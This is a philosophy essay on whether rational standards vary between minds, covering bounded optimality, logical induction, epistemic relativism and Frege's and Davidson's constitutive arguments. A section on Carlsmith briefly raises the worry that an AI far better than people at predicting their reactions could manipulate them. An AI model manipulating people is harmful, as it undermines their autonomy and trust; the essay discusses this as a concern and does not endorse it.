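Russell and Subramanian thought that Good's proposal looked for the optimum in the wrong place. If a chess player has to choose the best sequence of calculations for each move, then making that choice may be harder than choosing the move. They proposed assessing the whole program that produces an agent's behaviour over its lifetime. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program l_opt, where:

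l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) × U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

The symbols mean the following:

- M is the machine, including its speed and memory.
- L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and l is one of them.
- E is an environment (not evidence, as in Bayes' rule), and **E** is the set of environments the agent might face.
- p(E) is the probability of environment E, and Σ means adding up over all the environments in **E**.
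- Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that results when M runs l, including any delays while it computes.
- effects(Agent(l, M), E) is the history of the world that this behaviour brings about in E.
- U, the utility function, gives each such history a number for how good it is.
- V is the resulting average value of the program, and "argmax" picks out the program for which V is highest.

Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. Most of them can't play legal chess, but at least one would have the best expected tournament results, and it would be bounded-optimal however many blunders it made.

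Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with a machine that reads postcodes on letters and must sort each letter before the next arrives. Their figures for three decision rules show how the best program depends on the machine's speed. One rule takes five seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and another takes seven seconds and has a quality of 0.7. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and an unfinished reading is worth nothing. The five-second rule finishes in time half the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The seven-second rule is worth only 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. On a machine twice as fast, the rules are worth 0.375 and 0.455, so the cruder rule is the better choice only on the slower machine.

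A standard this sensitive to hardware might change with every new chip, so Russell and Subramanian defined a looser version that ignores constant differences in speed. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, its worst results in sufficiently complex environments at least match those of any rival on the original machine. The same program can then be "along the right lines" for a range of similar minds.

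### Checking a calculation

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapted bounded optimality to human psychology. They define the best possible mind for a given brain much as Russell and Subramanian define the best program, by its expected results over a lifetime. For a single decision they give a more usable formula:

h*(s₀, B, E) = argmax over h in H_B of {expected u(result) − expected cost(t_h, ρ, λ)}

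Here B is the brain and E its environment. The starting state s₀ consists of what the person has observed and already believes. H_B is the set of heuristics, or mental strategies, that the brain can carry out, h is one of them, and h* is the best. The term u(result) is the utility of the judgement or decision that the strategy produces. The cost depends on the time the strategy takes (t_h), the mental resources it uses (ρ), and what each unit of those resources would be worth elsewhere per unit of time (λ).

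Suppose a mind has finished a calculation with a 10 per cent chance of error, and an error would cost £10. Checking cuts the chance to 1 per cent. That reduces the expected loss from £1.00 to £0.10, so the check is worth £0.90 before its own cost. For one mind a check takes £0.10 worth of time and effort, and for another it takes £2.00 worth:

| Policy | Expected loss from error | Cost of checking | Total |
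|---|---|---|---|
| Either mind doesn't check | £1.00 | £0.00 | £1.00 |
| First mind checks | £0.10 | £0.10 | £0.20 |
| Second mind checks | £0.10 | £2.00 | £2.10 |

The first mind should check, but the second should not, because copying the first's habit of checking would leave it £1.10 worse off on average each time.

One formula therefore gives two correct policies. Russell and Subramanian call theirs a "machine-dependent standard", but a universalist can say that the formula is the standard and that a mind's abilities, like its evidence, are among the facts it applies to. For choices, this disagreement seems to be only about words, since both sides tell the same mind to check, for the same reason.

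Beliefs leave more room for disagreement. The mind that skips the check should presumably be 90 per cent confident of its answer, because its calculations are 90 per cent reliable. The Bayesian ideal requires it to be certain that the answer is right or certain that it is wrong, because arithmetic determines which. If 90 per cent confidence is fully rational for this mind, then a mind's limits affect which credences are rational as well as what is worth doing.

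### A standard for reasoners who can't see every consequence

Defending that claim requires saying which credences about logical and mathematical questions are reasonable before the answers are known. Otherwise, any opinion about the millionth digit of π would count as reasonable for a person who can't compute it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a partial answer.

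They imagine someone who knows exactly what a computer is programmed to do but not what it will output. If the output depends on an unseen coin toss, she has to look at the coin. If it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, she can find out by thinking alone. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this second sort of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. Nobody can coherently be more confident in a claim than in something it implies, so she would have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

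The proposal treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a credence of 0.3 means the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and the reasoner revises its prices every day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficient trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

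Suppose a reasoner prices a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n, and suppose 7s make up about a tenth of the digits, as they do among the digits computed so far. A trader who sells the reasoner one share in each statement receives 30 cents a share and pays out a dollar on about one share in ten, gaining an average of 20 cents a share indefinitely. To stop this without knowing the digits, the reasoner must move its price towards 10 cents, which is what a sensible person who couldn't calculate them would say.

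This requirement is weaker than the one in the Dutch book argument, which rules out credences that any set of bets could exploit. A trader who knows a deep theorem that would take centuries to prove may be able to exploit a logical inductor, but one who uses only efficient methods cannot do so indefinitely. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the requirement. They also proved, among other things, that the credences of any reasoner that meets it become coherent in the limit, and that such a reasoner learns many patterns among mathematical truths long before it can prove the individual cases.

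"Logical Induction" also acknowledges that its algorithm wastes resources, doesn't decide what to think about, and has guarantees only for the long run. The last limitation matters most here. The paper proves that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A reasoner could therefore be almost certain today, for no reason, that the millionth digit is a 9 and still satisfy the requirement.

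The standard set by bounded optimality varies between minds, but logical induction requires slow and fast reasoners to withstand the same class of traders. One could try matching the traders to each reasoner's capacities, but in its current form, logical induction is better evidence for a single standard that finite minds can meet than for one that changes with their capacities.

### Whose environment, and whose goals?

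Bounded optimality depends on a probability for each environment and on a utility function. Suppose Ruth and Omar, who disagreed about the next raven, have identical brains. The best program for such a brain will predict a black raven if the probabilities favour worlds where long runs continue, and a raven of another colour if they favour worlds where runs break. Knowing everything about Ruth and Omar's memory and speed would not help anyone choose between the two predictions.

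One could judge a mind's reasoning by how well it works in the environment the mind actually lives in, as ecological rationality does. Long runs have usually continued in this world, so by this standard Omar reasons badly. But this makes rationality depend on facts that a reasoner may be unable to discover. Lois was not irrational to eat contaminated fish when she had no way of knowing it was contaminated. If contaminated fish arrived only on Tuesdays, a superstitious rule against eating fish on Tuesdays would serve her better than her own policy, but following it for no reason would hardly make her more rational.

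Lieder and Griffiths have a version of this standard for reasoners who don't know their environment. It averages over the environments a person might be in, given the information she has acquired through experience and evolution, instead of using the true environment. Calculating that average requires a prior, and facts about memory and speed do not determine which priors are reasonable.

Choosing a utility function raises a similar difficulty. As Icard explains, theorists have used utility to mean success at a task set by an experimenter, the number of an organism's offspring, pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, and objective goodness. Constant, exhausting watchfulness for danger might be the best way to leave descendants but a poor way to enjoy life. Icard accepts that any judgment about which way of proceeding is resource-rational depends on which outcomes count as good and which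 limits hold.

This is a serious limitation, but universalist views that rely on coherence alone have it too, because the ordinary rule for choice also takes credences and goals as given. Someone who thinks that evidence gives everyone the same reasons can add those reasons to a formula that allows for limited capacities.

### Deliberating about deliberation

Another objection is that there is no natural point at which to stop accounting for the effort of thinking. Thorstad gives the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement. At the simplest level, her options are sums of money. But she can also choose how to decide on a sum, so her options should include methods of deliberation. She might choose among those methods carefully or carelessly, which adds another set of options, and so on without end. Each addition makes the problem harder, and it soon becomes unlike any problem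 a limited person could face.

Some economists have tried to use mathematics to make the series of growing problems manageable. Barton Lipman showed in 1991 how the problems can converge to one that contains all the options at every level, and Philippe Mongin discussed results in which deliberation beyond some level always leads to the same action. Thorstad doubts that people with limited minds face such problems.

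Lieder and Griffiths reply that the thinker doesn't have to solve the optimisation problem, because evolution, learning and upbringing have usually given her a good rule to follow. The formula also shows why she shouldn't try to apply it herself. Suppose the first mind in the checking example needed £1.00 worth of effort to work out whether checking was worthwhile. That is more than the £0.90 the check could save, so its best policy is to check by habit. If deliberating about how to deliberate saves more than the effort it takes, it is part of the best program.

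This answers the regress but leaves open whether anything ever finds the best program. Icard cites Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who argue that identifying the best strategy under limited resources is often as hard as the original task, and Patricia Rich and colleagues, who suggest that evolution faces the same barrier. If they are right, the bounded optimum is attainable only in the sense that the machine could run the best program if it had it. Defenders of the bounded standard complained that nobody could meet the Bayesian ideal, but a mind may have no practical way of meeting theirs either, though it might get close.

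Thorstad rejects Simon's practice of judging an action by the deliberation behind it. He argues for assessing the two separately, because a sensible way of deliberating can still lead to a mistake. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Thorstad cites evidence that people who answer quickly are often aware of the risk of error. Answering quickly may be a sensible use of their time, even though the answer is wrong. A universalist can welcome separate assessments, because they allow the best method to vary between minds while 10 cents remains a mistake for all of them.

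### Can limits excuse anything?

The most damaging objection to the capacity view is that any behaviour is optimal under some description of the machine. If L_M contains only one program, that program is the best one available. Omar's brain might be a machine that can't expect a run to continue, in which case his expectation about the next raven can't be criticised.

Researchers in this tradition tend to explain failings as the effects of limits. *More Than Irrational* (2025), a paper on modelling people with imperfect memories, describes the approach as one that treats irrationality as the result of using rational techniques with limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths advise researchers whose models don't match people's behaviour to consider refining their assumptions about the mind's limits, and then to try again. That may be good scientific practice, but someone judging whether behaviour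 is rational would learn nothing by adding limits until it came out as optimal.

The answer is to establish the limits independently. In one kind of experiment, people watch a screen of moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, earning points for correct answers. Researchers calculated how long a person with noisy perception should watch before answering in order to earn points as fast as possible. People watch for longer than that, so they fall short even of a standard that allows for their limits. They err by taking too long, whereas psychologists usually complain about hasty judgement. Lieder and Griffiths say that researchers can stop refining a model once they have made reasonable attempts to capture the known constraints, even if people still fall well short of it.

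Measuring a mind's limits independently doesn't settle which of them should count. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that counting and recalling memories may be among the brain's basic operations while applying Bayes' theorem is not. A strict Bayesian would say that the inability to apply the theorem is a large part of what makes people irrational, and that calling it a hardware limit only renames the fault. Lieder and Griffiths present resource-rational analysis as a method for building models of the mind, and deny that it is a new standard for judging people. Lieder (2020), summarizing his own research, goes further and redefines human rationality as reasoning with the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited resources.

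A defender could allow only general shortages, such as too little time, memory or energy, to count as excuses. This would excuse the person who can't compute a digit of π and the mind that lacks the resources to check its sums, but not Omar. Expecting a run to break takes as much memory as expecting it to continue, since he has to remember the run either way, and neither prediction takes more time or energy. Because his trouble is not a lack of resources, a standard that made every allowance for limited capacities would still need another reason to prefer Ruth's prediction.

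## The case that standards hold only relative to a system of reasoning

Epistemic relativists think it is a mistake to look for a further reason to prefer Ruth's prediction. By her way of reasoning, a hundred black ravens justify expecting the next one to be black, and by Omar's they justify expecting some other colour. According to relativists, nothing outside the two ways of reasoning makes either of them right.

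### Boghossian's three claims

The usual statement of the view comes from a critic, the philosopher Paul Boghossian, in his book *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). Boghossian (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, repeats its three claims, which in simpler words are:

1. There are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of information justifies.
2. When someone says that certain evidence justifies a belief, the most that can be true is that it does so according to the way of reasoning the speaker accepts.
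3. There are many fundamentally different ways of reasoning, and no fact makes any of them more correct than the others.

This view is modeled on the relativity of motion. A ship may be moving relative to the shore and at rest relative to a passenger in its cabin, and there is no further fact about whether it is really moving. The second claim treats justification the same way. The third claim is needed because, as Boghossian points out in *Epistemic Relativism*, without it one way of reasoning might be privileged, and everyone could then assess beliefs by that one.

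Boghossian takes the attractions of relativism seriously. Relativism does away with the absolute facts that critics of realism find mysterious. Such facts would also be hard to discover, since every inquiry relies on some way of reasoning, and using a rule seems a poor way to show that it is correct. And history seems to include people who reasoned by different rules.

### Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine

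Boghossian's main example, taken from the philosopher Richard Rorty, is the early seventeenth-century dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine. With his telescope, Galileo had seen the phases of Venus, the moons of Jupiter and thousands of unfamiliar stars, and he thought these observations supported Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun. Bellarmine warned him not to promote the theory. MacFarlane, in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, notes that the popular story of Bellarmine refusing to look through the telescope is apocryphal, and that the example works better without it. If Bellarmine did look, the two men had the same evidence and drew different conclusions.

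Galileo relied on deduction, induction and observation, the principle that what people seem to see in suitable conditions gives them some justification for believing it. Bellarmine also accepted a principle that MacFarlane and Boghossian call Revelation, on which the Bible's statements about the heavens give people some justification for believing them. Bellarmine could have defended Revelation only by citing the Bible. But Galileo could not have defended observation without using his senses, or induction without assuming that the past was a guide to the future. The relativist concludes that neither man could justifiably believe his own way of reasoning was correct. The relativist also holds that if there were absolute facts about justification, people should be able to discover them, and infers that there are none.

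Kusch's *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited* sets out this argument in steps and explains which ones Boghossian rejects. Boghossian thinks people are entitled to use their own way of reasoning until they meet a rival impressive enough to raise a legitimate doubt about it. He also thinks a circular defence of a principle is objectionable only once the principle is in doubt for some other reason. As MacFarlane explains, the rival must be coherent and have a good record in the actual world, so an imaginary civilisation of advanced aliens who reject elementary logic does not count.

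This works well against Omar, who has no record of success, but it may not work against artificial minds. A machine that reasoned by different fundamental principles and had an impressive record would meet Boghossian's own conditions for a legitimate challenge, and people could no longer take their entitlement for granted.

Boghossian also denies that Bellarmine had a fundamentally different system of reasoning from Galileo's. Bellarmine relied on observation to read the Bible, on induction to expect its text to be the same the next day, and on deduction to work out what it implied about the heavens. He could also see the sun and the stars, so it would have been arbitrary to trust observation on earth and ignore it in the sky. Boghossian suggests that Bellarmine must have thought there was ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of God, in which case he and Galileo shared their basic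 principles.

MacFarlane replies that the principles give people only some justification, which other considerations can outweigh. Induction sometimes conflicts with observation, yet nobody concludes that accepting both is incoherent. Someone who also accepted Revelation would have one more source to balance against the rest, and might demand more evidence before believing anything that contradicted the Bible. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, likewise trace the dispute to how Bellarmine and Galileo each weighed one principle against another. They argue that the two procedures were equally rational and that neither man could justify his without circularity.

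MacFarlane suggests that a Bayesian can explain the case. Bellarmine started with a very high credence in a literal reading of the Bible, so he needed stronger evidence than Galileo did, and given that starting point he was no less justified. Boghossian calls this "absolutist relativism", because it applies one rule to everybody. He compares it to table manners. Slurping noodles is rude in the West and can be polite in Japan, but both verdicts follow from the rule that people should follow local custom. He finds the view coherent but thinks it weakens the relativist's case. Someone who accepts even one absolute rule can no longer object that absolute rules are mysterious or impossible to discover, and has to explain why there are so few of them.

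### Street's evolutionary argument

Sharon Street argues from the origins of human judgement that there are no absolute facts about reasons. Her example in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009) is the fact that all the tigers people have met so far were carnivorous, which seems to be a reason to believe that the next one will be too. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a seminar handout, separates two claims someone might make about such a fact. The likelihood claim is that the fact makes it more likely that the next tiger will be carnivorous. The reason claim is that the fact is a reason to believe this because it makes it more likely.

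Street's argument against realists runs as follows:

1. A realist about reasons for belief must hold that either the reason claim or the likelihood claim is a truth about reasons that is independent of people's attitudes.
2. Suppose she chooses the reason claim. She must then accept or reject a certain account of belief, on which a creature believes something only if it treats considerations bearing on the truth of the matter as reasons for or against believing it.
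3. If she accepts this account, nobody can go badly wrong about the reason claim, because a creature that ignored it would have no beliefs. The claim then depends on attitudes that all believers have, so it is not an independent truth.
4. If she rejects the account, she must explain why people's judgements about reasons match the independent truths, given that evolution has shaped those judgements.
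5. If evolution had nothing to do with those truths, the match would be a coincidence. If she says instead that grasping the truths helped people's ancestors to survive, she is offering a scientific hypothesis, and there is a better one, which is that judging in these ways helped them to survive whether or not any independent truths existed.
6. If she chooses the likelihood claim at the start, she faces the same problem.

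Street concludes that reasons for belief depend on attitudes. To support the third step, she describes a man named Ben who says that there is intelligent life on the moon. He grants that conditions there make it unlikely, but he cares only about whether the idea is amusing. Street thinks that he doesn't really believe it. According to the handout, even if Ben's attitude about the moon isn't a belief, he could still weigh the arguments for and against the reason claim in the normal way and wrongly conclude that it was false. If so, a person can be mistaken about the reason claim even on the account of belief that Street uses.

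The fifth step looks weaker for belief than for morality. Street's paper opens with a remark by W. V. O. Quine that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. Ancestors who expected tigers to be harmless presumably left few descendants, which would explain why people's expectations about tigers are usually accurate. A realist also has to explain why people are right to treat facts about past tigers as reasons for those expectations, but this may not need a separate causal explanation. Perhaps a fact is a reason because it reliably indicates the truth, in which case evolution also favoured good judgements about reasons when it favoured accurate expectations. The handout makes the general point that Street overlooks such non-causal explanations, and *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) likewise concludes that neither side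 of her dilemma does realists much harm.

Omar accepts the reason claim, since he thinks that a hundred black ravens make another black one less likely and treats that as a reason. His dispute with Ruth is about likelihood, so the relevant step is the sixth. Evolution could explain why most people side with Ruth even if no independent fact about likelihood favoured her, but that doesn't show there is no such fact.

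### Does relativism refute itself?

Someone who argues for relativism presumably thinks that other people have a reason to accept it. If that reason is absolute, relativism is false. If it holds only within the relativist's own system of reasoning, her opponents can ignore it.

A relativist can answer that Boghossian's three claims are about justification, so they could be true, in the ordinary sense, even if nobody had an absolute reason to believe them. She can also argue from principles her opponents accept, as anyone does in an argument, so they can't dismiss her conclusion by pointing out that the principles are theirs. Cuneo's objection to people who deny that there are any reasons for belief had the same limit.

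Relativism is harder to defend when relativists also claim that everyone is committed to it. Street has held that practical reasons depend on a person's normative point of view, and that this theory is true from every possible point of view. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that the second claim is inconsistent with what she says about reasons for belief.

### Endorsing a system that is no more correct than its rivals

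Boghossian's main objection is that nobody can accept a way of reasoning while being a relativist about it. Suppose Ruth becomes a relativist but goes on reasoning as before. Her way of reasoning seems to consist of general principles, such as that a long unbroken run justifies expecting it to continue. Accepting a principle normally means believing it is true, but this one states an absolute fact about justification, and she now denies that such facts exist. If she thinks such principles are false, she is accepting a set of falsehoods. She could say instead that they are incomplete, like "Tom is taller than", but it makes little sense to accept a fragment of a claim.

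Ruth could say only that the ravens justify her prediction according to her way of reasoning. But Omar can agree with that, just as someone who rejects Genghis Khan's values can agree that mass killing was permissible according to them. Ruth would then be describing her own way of reasoning and no longer criticising Omar's.

The claim that no system is more correct than another faces a further difficulty. One system includes the principle that a long run justifies expecting the run to continue, and another includes its denial. If there are no absolute facts about justification, the principle is false and its denial is true, so the second system is more correct on this point. Omar's principle that a long run justifies expecting a break would also be false. The most correct system would apparently be a sceptic's, which denies every such principle.

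Rosen (2007), in *The Case against Epistemic Relativism*, suggests that a "dogged relativist" might respond that accepting a way of reasoning means committing oneself to instructions for revising one's opinions. The instruction "Expect long runs to continue!" is neither true nor false, so Ruth can adopt it without believing anything that relativism denies. Boghossian's reply discusses three problems with this proposal.

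The first problem is that evidence often permits a belief without requiring it, whereas an instruction always requires something. Rosen proposes expressing the permission as an instruction to either believe the claim or suspend judgement. Boghossian replies that suspending judgement involves considering the question, which a permission doesn't require. The problem seems minor, since a relativist could add permissions to her list of instructions.

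A more serious problem is how to tell an instruction about evidence from one about, say, peace of mind. Rosen answers that Ruth accepts hers because she thinks it leads to true beliefs, and that she is committed to dropping it if she finds that it doesn't. But then an instruction is correct exactly when it is reliable. Ruth must think Omar's is unreliable, so she can't also think it is as correct as hers.

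The relativist must still explain why Ruth's instructions should have any authority, even over her. Rosen suggests that anyone who accepts an instruction has a reason to follow it. Boghossian objects that a man who accepted an instruction to rid the world of fair-haired men would have no reason to do so. Rosen's fallback is that people must not accept an instruction and then fail to act on it, but the man could meet that requirement by giving up the instruction. The requirement is also absolute. Rosen points out that someone can be a relativist about belief without being one about action, but if absolute requirements on belief are mysterious, absolute requirements on action should be too.

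Some philosophers apply relativism to truth instead. On their view, Ruth and Omar disagree about a single claim, that the ravens justify her prediction, and the claim is true by her standards and false by his. Wright (2008), in *Fear of Relativism*, recasts relativism in this form but thinks it still fails. As Kusch explains, one of Wright's objections is that the principles in Ruth's system would also be true only relative to some standard, which would consist of further principles, and so on without end. Ruth could say that each principle is true relative to the rest of her system. But then any principle she had not yet adopted would already be false by her standards, and she could never have good grounds for adopting it.

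### Field's evaluativism and Stich's pluralism

Boghossian's argument assumes that accepting a principle means either believing a proposition or obeying an instruction. Expressivists say that calling a belief justified expresses a favourable attitude to it rather than describing a fact. Hartry Field combines this idea with relativism in a view he calls evaluativism. In *Epistemology without metaphysics*, he denies that norms for belief can be correct or incorrect in any straightforward sense. He thinks some can still be better than others given a person's goals, but doubts that any are best.

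On this view, when Ruth calls Omar's expectation unjustified, she is criticising it, so Omar can't simply agree, as he could if she were only describing her system. She can also prefer her norm to his while admitting that no fact makes it the correct one. If she wants true beliefs, she can point out that her norm has led to more of them than his. But she has to use some norms to find this out. Field discusses this circularity and how norms can rationally change over time. Field (2018) argues in *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective* that the view allows fundamental changes even in how people deduce, generalise and rely on their senses.

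This is a good answer to Boghossian, but the relativism that remains is weaker than one might expect. If Ruth and Omar both want true beliefs, and long runs usually continue in their world, then her norm serves their shared goal better than his. This is an ordinary fact that doesn't depend on how either of them reasons. Field only has to deny that there is a further fact about which norm is correct. That denial matters most when minds have different goals, because then Ruth couldn't say that a mind with no interest in truth had made a factual mistake.

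Philosophers still disagree about how strong the case against relativism is. In a report on the state of the humanities, Boghossian, Kwame Anthony Appiah and others called it "overwhelming". In *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux*, Leiter (2026) objects that Field defends a view Field himself calls relativism, and that Quine and Rudolf Carnap held views with similar implications. Carnap thought that the question whether chairs exist has an answer only within a linguistic framework, and that people choose frameworks on practical grounds. Appiah had said that Carnap and Quine would be astonished to learn that they had made reasons for belief relative to political reasons. Leiter replies that he never said "political", and that Boghossian had defined the view under attack more broadly, as the view that epistemic values are relative to moral or practical ones.

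Stephen Stich went further than Field in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) by asking why people should want true beliefs at all. A belief can be true only given some way of matching brain states with states of the world. Stich argued that the usual way is one of many, and that people inherited it without choosing it. He thought most people would stop valuing truth for its own sake once they understood this. True beliefs aren't always useful either, since a man who is right about when his flight leaves may catch it and die in a crash. Stich concluded that people should judge a way of reasoning by how well it brings about the things they value. Because people's values and circumstances differ, the best way of reasoning for one person may be bad for another.

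In Boghossian's terms, this is another absolutist relativism, because under it everyone should reason in whatever way serves their values. It resembles the formula under which one mind should check its calculations and another need not, except that it gives accuracy no special place. A universalist could accept it as a theory of which habits are worth having and still hold that a comforting falsehood is unjustified.

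### Eklund's problem of rival concepts

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) raises a problem for universalists as well as relativists. Eklund mostly discusses words such as "right" and "ought", but the problem also arises for "rational". Suppose Omar's community has the word "omrational". Its members use it as other people use "rational", to criticise beliefs and to decide what to believe, but they apply it to different beliefs, such as the expectation that a long run will break. Suppose too that both words refer to real properties. Then Ruth's claim that her prediction is rational and Omar's claim that his is omrational are both true, and they don't contradict each other.

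Ruth might add that people ought to believe what is rational, regardless of what is omrational. But Omar's community could have its own counterpart of "ought", by which people should believe what is omrational. So even if a universalist proved that there were absolute facts about rationality, there might be equally absolute facts about omrationality, and she would still have to explain why people should follow the facts about rationality instead.

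One solution Eklund considers is that a word's role in guiding people determines what it refers to. "Rational" and "omrational" play the same role, so they would refer to the same property, and one community would be wrong about which beliefs have it. The communities would then really disagree, but a defender of this solution has to explain how a role could fix a word's reference when the two communities apply their words so differently. Expressivists can explain the disagreement more easily, because they think Ruth and Omar disagree simply by endorsing conflicting ways of forming beliefs, but they give up the idea that a fact settles who is right.

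### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

A person can doubt that all minds would do philosophy the same way without being a relativist about evidence in general. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, discusses this possibility in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), an essay about how AI systems will apply human concepts in situations unlike any that people have faced. Philosophers often use reflective equilibrium to extend concepts to new cases, but there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to a question such as whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. People might still want AI systems to extend them the way humans would, because that way is their own. Carlsmith therefore suggests that teaching a system philosophy may be more like raising it in a particular culture than like teaching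 it mathematics.

He calls a somewhat inhuman way of extending concepts "schmilosophy" and a somewhat inhuman concept of honesty "schmonesty". An AI system that started with schmonesty and refined it by schmilosophy might still be honest by human standards in the cases that matter, though not in every case. He worries more about manipulation. A system far better than people at predicting their reactions would constantly have to judge which ways of influencing them were manipulative. It could not always ask them, because they might not understand the situation or their answer might depend on how the system described it.

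Carlsmith leaves open that human philosophy is correct in some absolute sense, rather than one option among equals. Ethics is his clearest example of a subject that may have no objectively right method, but he expects similar doubts elsewhere, such as about whether an old concept still applies after a scientific theory changes. He finds it plausible that different alien species would converge on similar methods for predicting whether a new technology is safe, and he doesn't claim that all reasoning is contingent in this way. He also leaves open that humans differ in their philosophical methods, and that an AI system could be safe without reasoning exactly as they do. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do human-like philosophy, and thinks the harder problem is getting them to actually do it.

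These doubts don't help Omar with the next raven, because he and Ruth can go and look at it. They bear more on whether to call him irrational, since a mind with a different philosophical method might use that word differently even if it agreed with Ruth about every bird.

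## The case that anything able to reason must share the basic standard

Relativism depends on there being minds that differ in their most fundamental principles. Omar is a poor example because he counts the ravens correctly, remembers them, and sees that his prediction contradicts Ruth's. Some philosophers think no mind could differ from Ruth's in its most fundamental principles. They hold that following certain rules is part of what reasoning is, much as following the rules of chess is part of playing chess. Philosophers call such views constitutive.

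### Frege's logical aliens

In *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict human ones. His opponents held that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work. On their view, the law that every object is identical with itself means roughly that people in 1893 cannot take an object to differ from itself, though other beings might. Frege said that such beings would show a previously unknown kind of madness.

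James Conant's *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (1991) reconstructs Frege's argument. Once someone has imagined aliens who reason by a different logic, it is natural to ask whether they or humans are right. An opponent who understands the question has conceded that being right is more than thinking as some population does. If he refuses to consider it, he must still say how the aliens' judgements relate to human ones. If he says that they conflict, he means that both can't be true, and so he relies on the logic he wanted to treat as a local habit. If he says only that they differ, then, as Conant puts it, the two sets of judgements disagree no more than the moos of two cows do, and he has no grounds for saying that the aliens think anything.

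Scholars dispute whether Frege went that far. He wrote that people can suppose some beings reject a law of logic, but can't suppose that these beings are right to do so. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker took him to mean that such beings do think, but very badly. Frege also considered the idea that anyone who discards the law of identity must in the end give up judging altogether, though he may not have endorsed it.

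People contradict themselves and go on thinking, so illogical thought can't be strictly impossible. If it were, the rules of logic would also be useless as advice, since nobody could break them. But a constitutive view can be less strict. A chess player who absentmindedly moves a knight illegally is still playing chess if she takes the move back when someone points it out, but not if she says the rules for knights don't matter. Likewise, someone can contradict herself and still count as a thinker, as long as she accepts, once she notices, that something has gone wrong.

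Requiring every thinker to reject all contradictions may ask too much. The philosopher Graham Priest holds that some contradictions are true, including one that arises from the sentence "This sentence is false". He has defended this view with careful arguments for decades, so he is plainly thinking. But he rejects most contradictions, and he could not argue against anyone unless he treated some claims as ruling out others. The requirement that all thinkers share may be only that accepting some claims counts against accepting others.

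A constitutive view also leaves open why the laws of logic hold. *Logical Aliens?* (2022), a German paper defending Frege, argues that a constitutive view alone can't answer his attack on theories that base logic on natural facts about thinkers. Frege thought the laws hold independently of any thinker, so any beings whose thinking violated them would be mistaken.

### Davidson on interpretation

Donald Davidson extended the argument from logic to belief in general. In papers from the 1970s, he asked how anyone could find out what a stranger believes. In one example, two people watch a ketch sail by, and one says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (The two boats are alike except that a yawl's rear mast stands further back.) The speaker may have mistaken the boat, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for ketches. The listener can't tell what he believes without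 knowing what his words mean, and vice versa.

With a speaker of an unknown language, this difficulty affects every sentence. Davidson's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. An interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts, and in what circumstances.
2. Whether he accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes.
3. To make progress, the interpreter has to assume that his beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true, at least about things in plain view.
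4. Without this assumption, she could make any translation fit by crediting him with strange enough beliefs, so she would have no grounds for attributing any particular belief to him.
5. A creature has no beliefs beyond those that a fully informed interpreter could discover.
6. Therefore any creature with beliefs is largely consistent and largely right.

Philosophers call the assumption in the third step the principle of charity. Davidson supported it by arguing that what a belief is about depends on the person's other beliefs. If a man said that ravens were made of paper, lived in the sea and were larger than houses, we would doubt whether he had any beliefs about ravens.

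In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed that the interpreter should instead look for beliefs that make sense in the speaker's situation, even if they are false. A medieval farmer who said that the sun went round the earth was making an understandable mistake, and a translation that made his statement true would be worse. Most of the argument still holds under Grandy's assumption, but the conclusion that believers must be largely right is weakened.

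The fifth step is more doubtful, because a creature might have beliefs that no human could work out. Davidson replied that even an all-knowing interpreter would have to assume that the creature mostly agreed with it. Since such an interpreter makes no mistakes, a creature that mostly agreed with it would be mostly right. Critics answered that this describes what would follow if such an interpreter existed and could understand the creature, which is the point in dispute.

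Even if the argument works, reasoners can still differ a great deal. Ruth can interpret Omar easily. She could also interpret Cardinal Bellarmine, or the man who thinks a secret committee fakes every observation of space, because each shares most of her everyday beliefs. The argument counts only against a being that was like Omar about everything. Such a being would expect the floor to give way because it had always held. After hearing people use "raven" for ravens many times, it would expect them to use the word for something else next time, so nobody could match its sounds to its surroundings for long.

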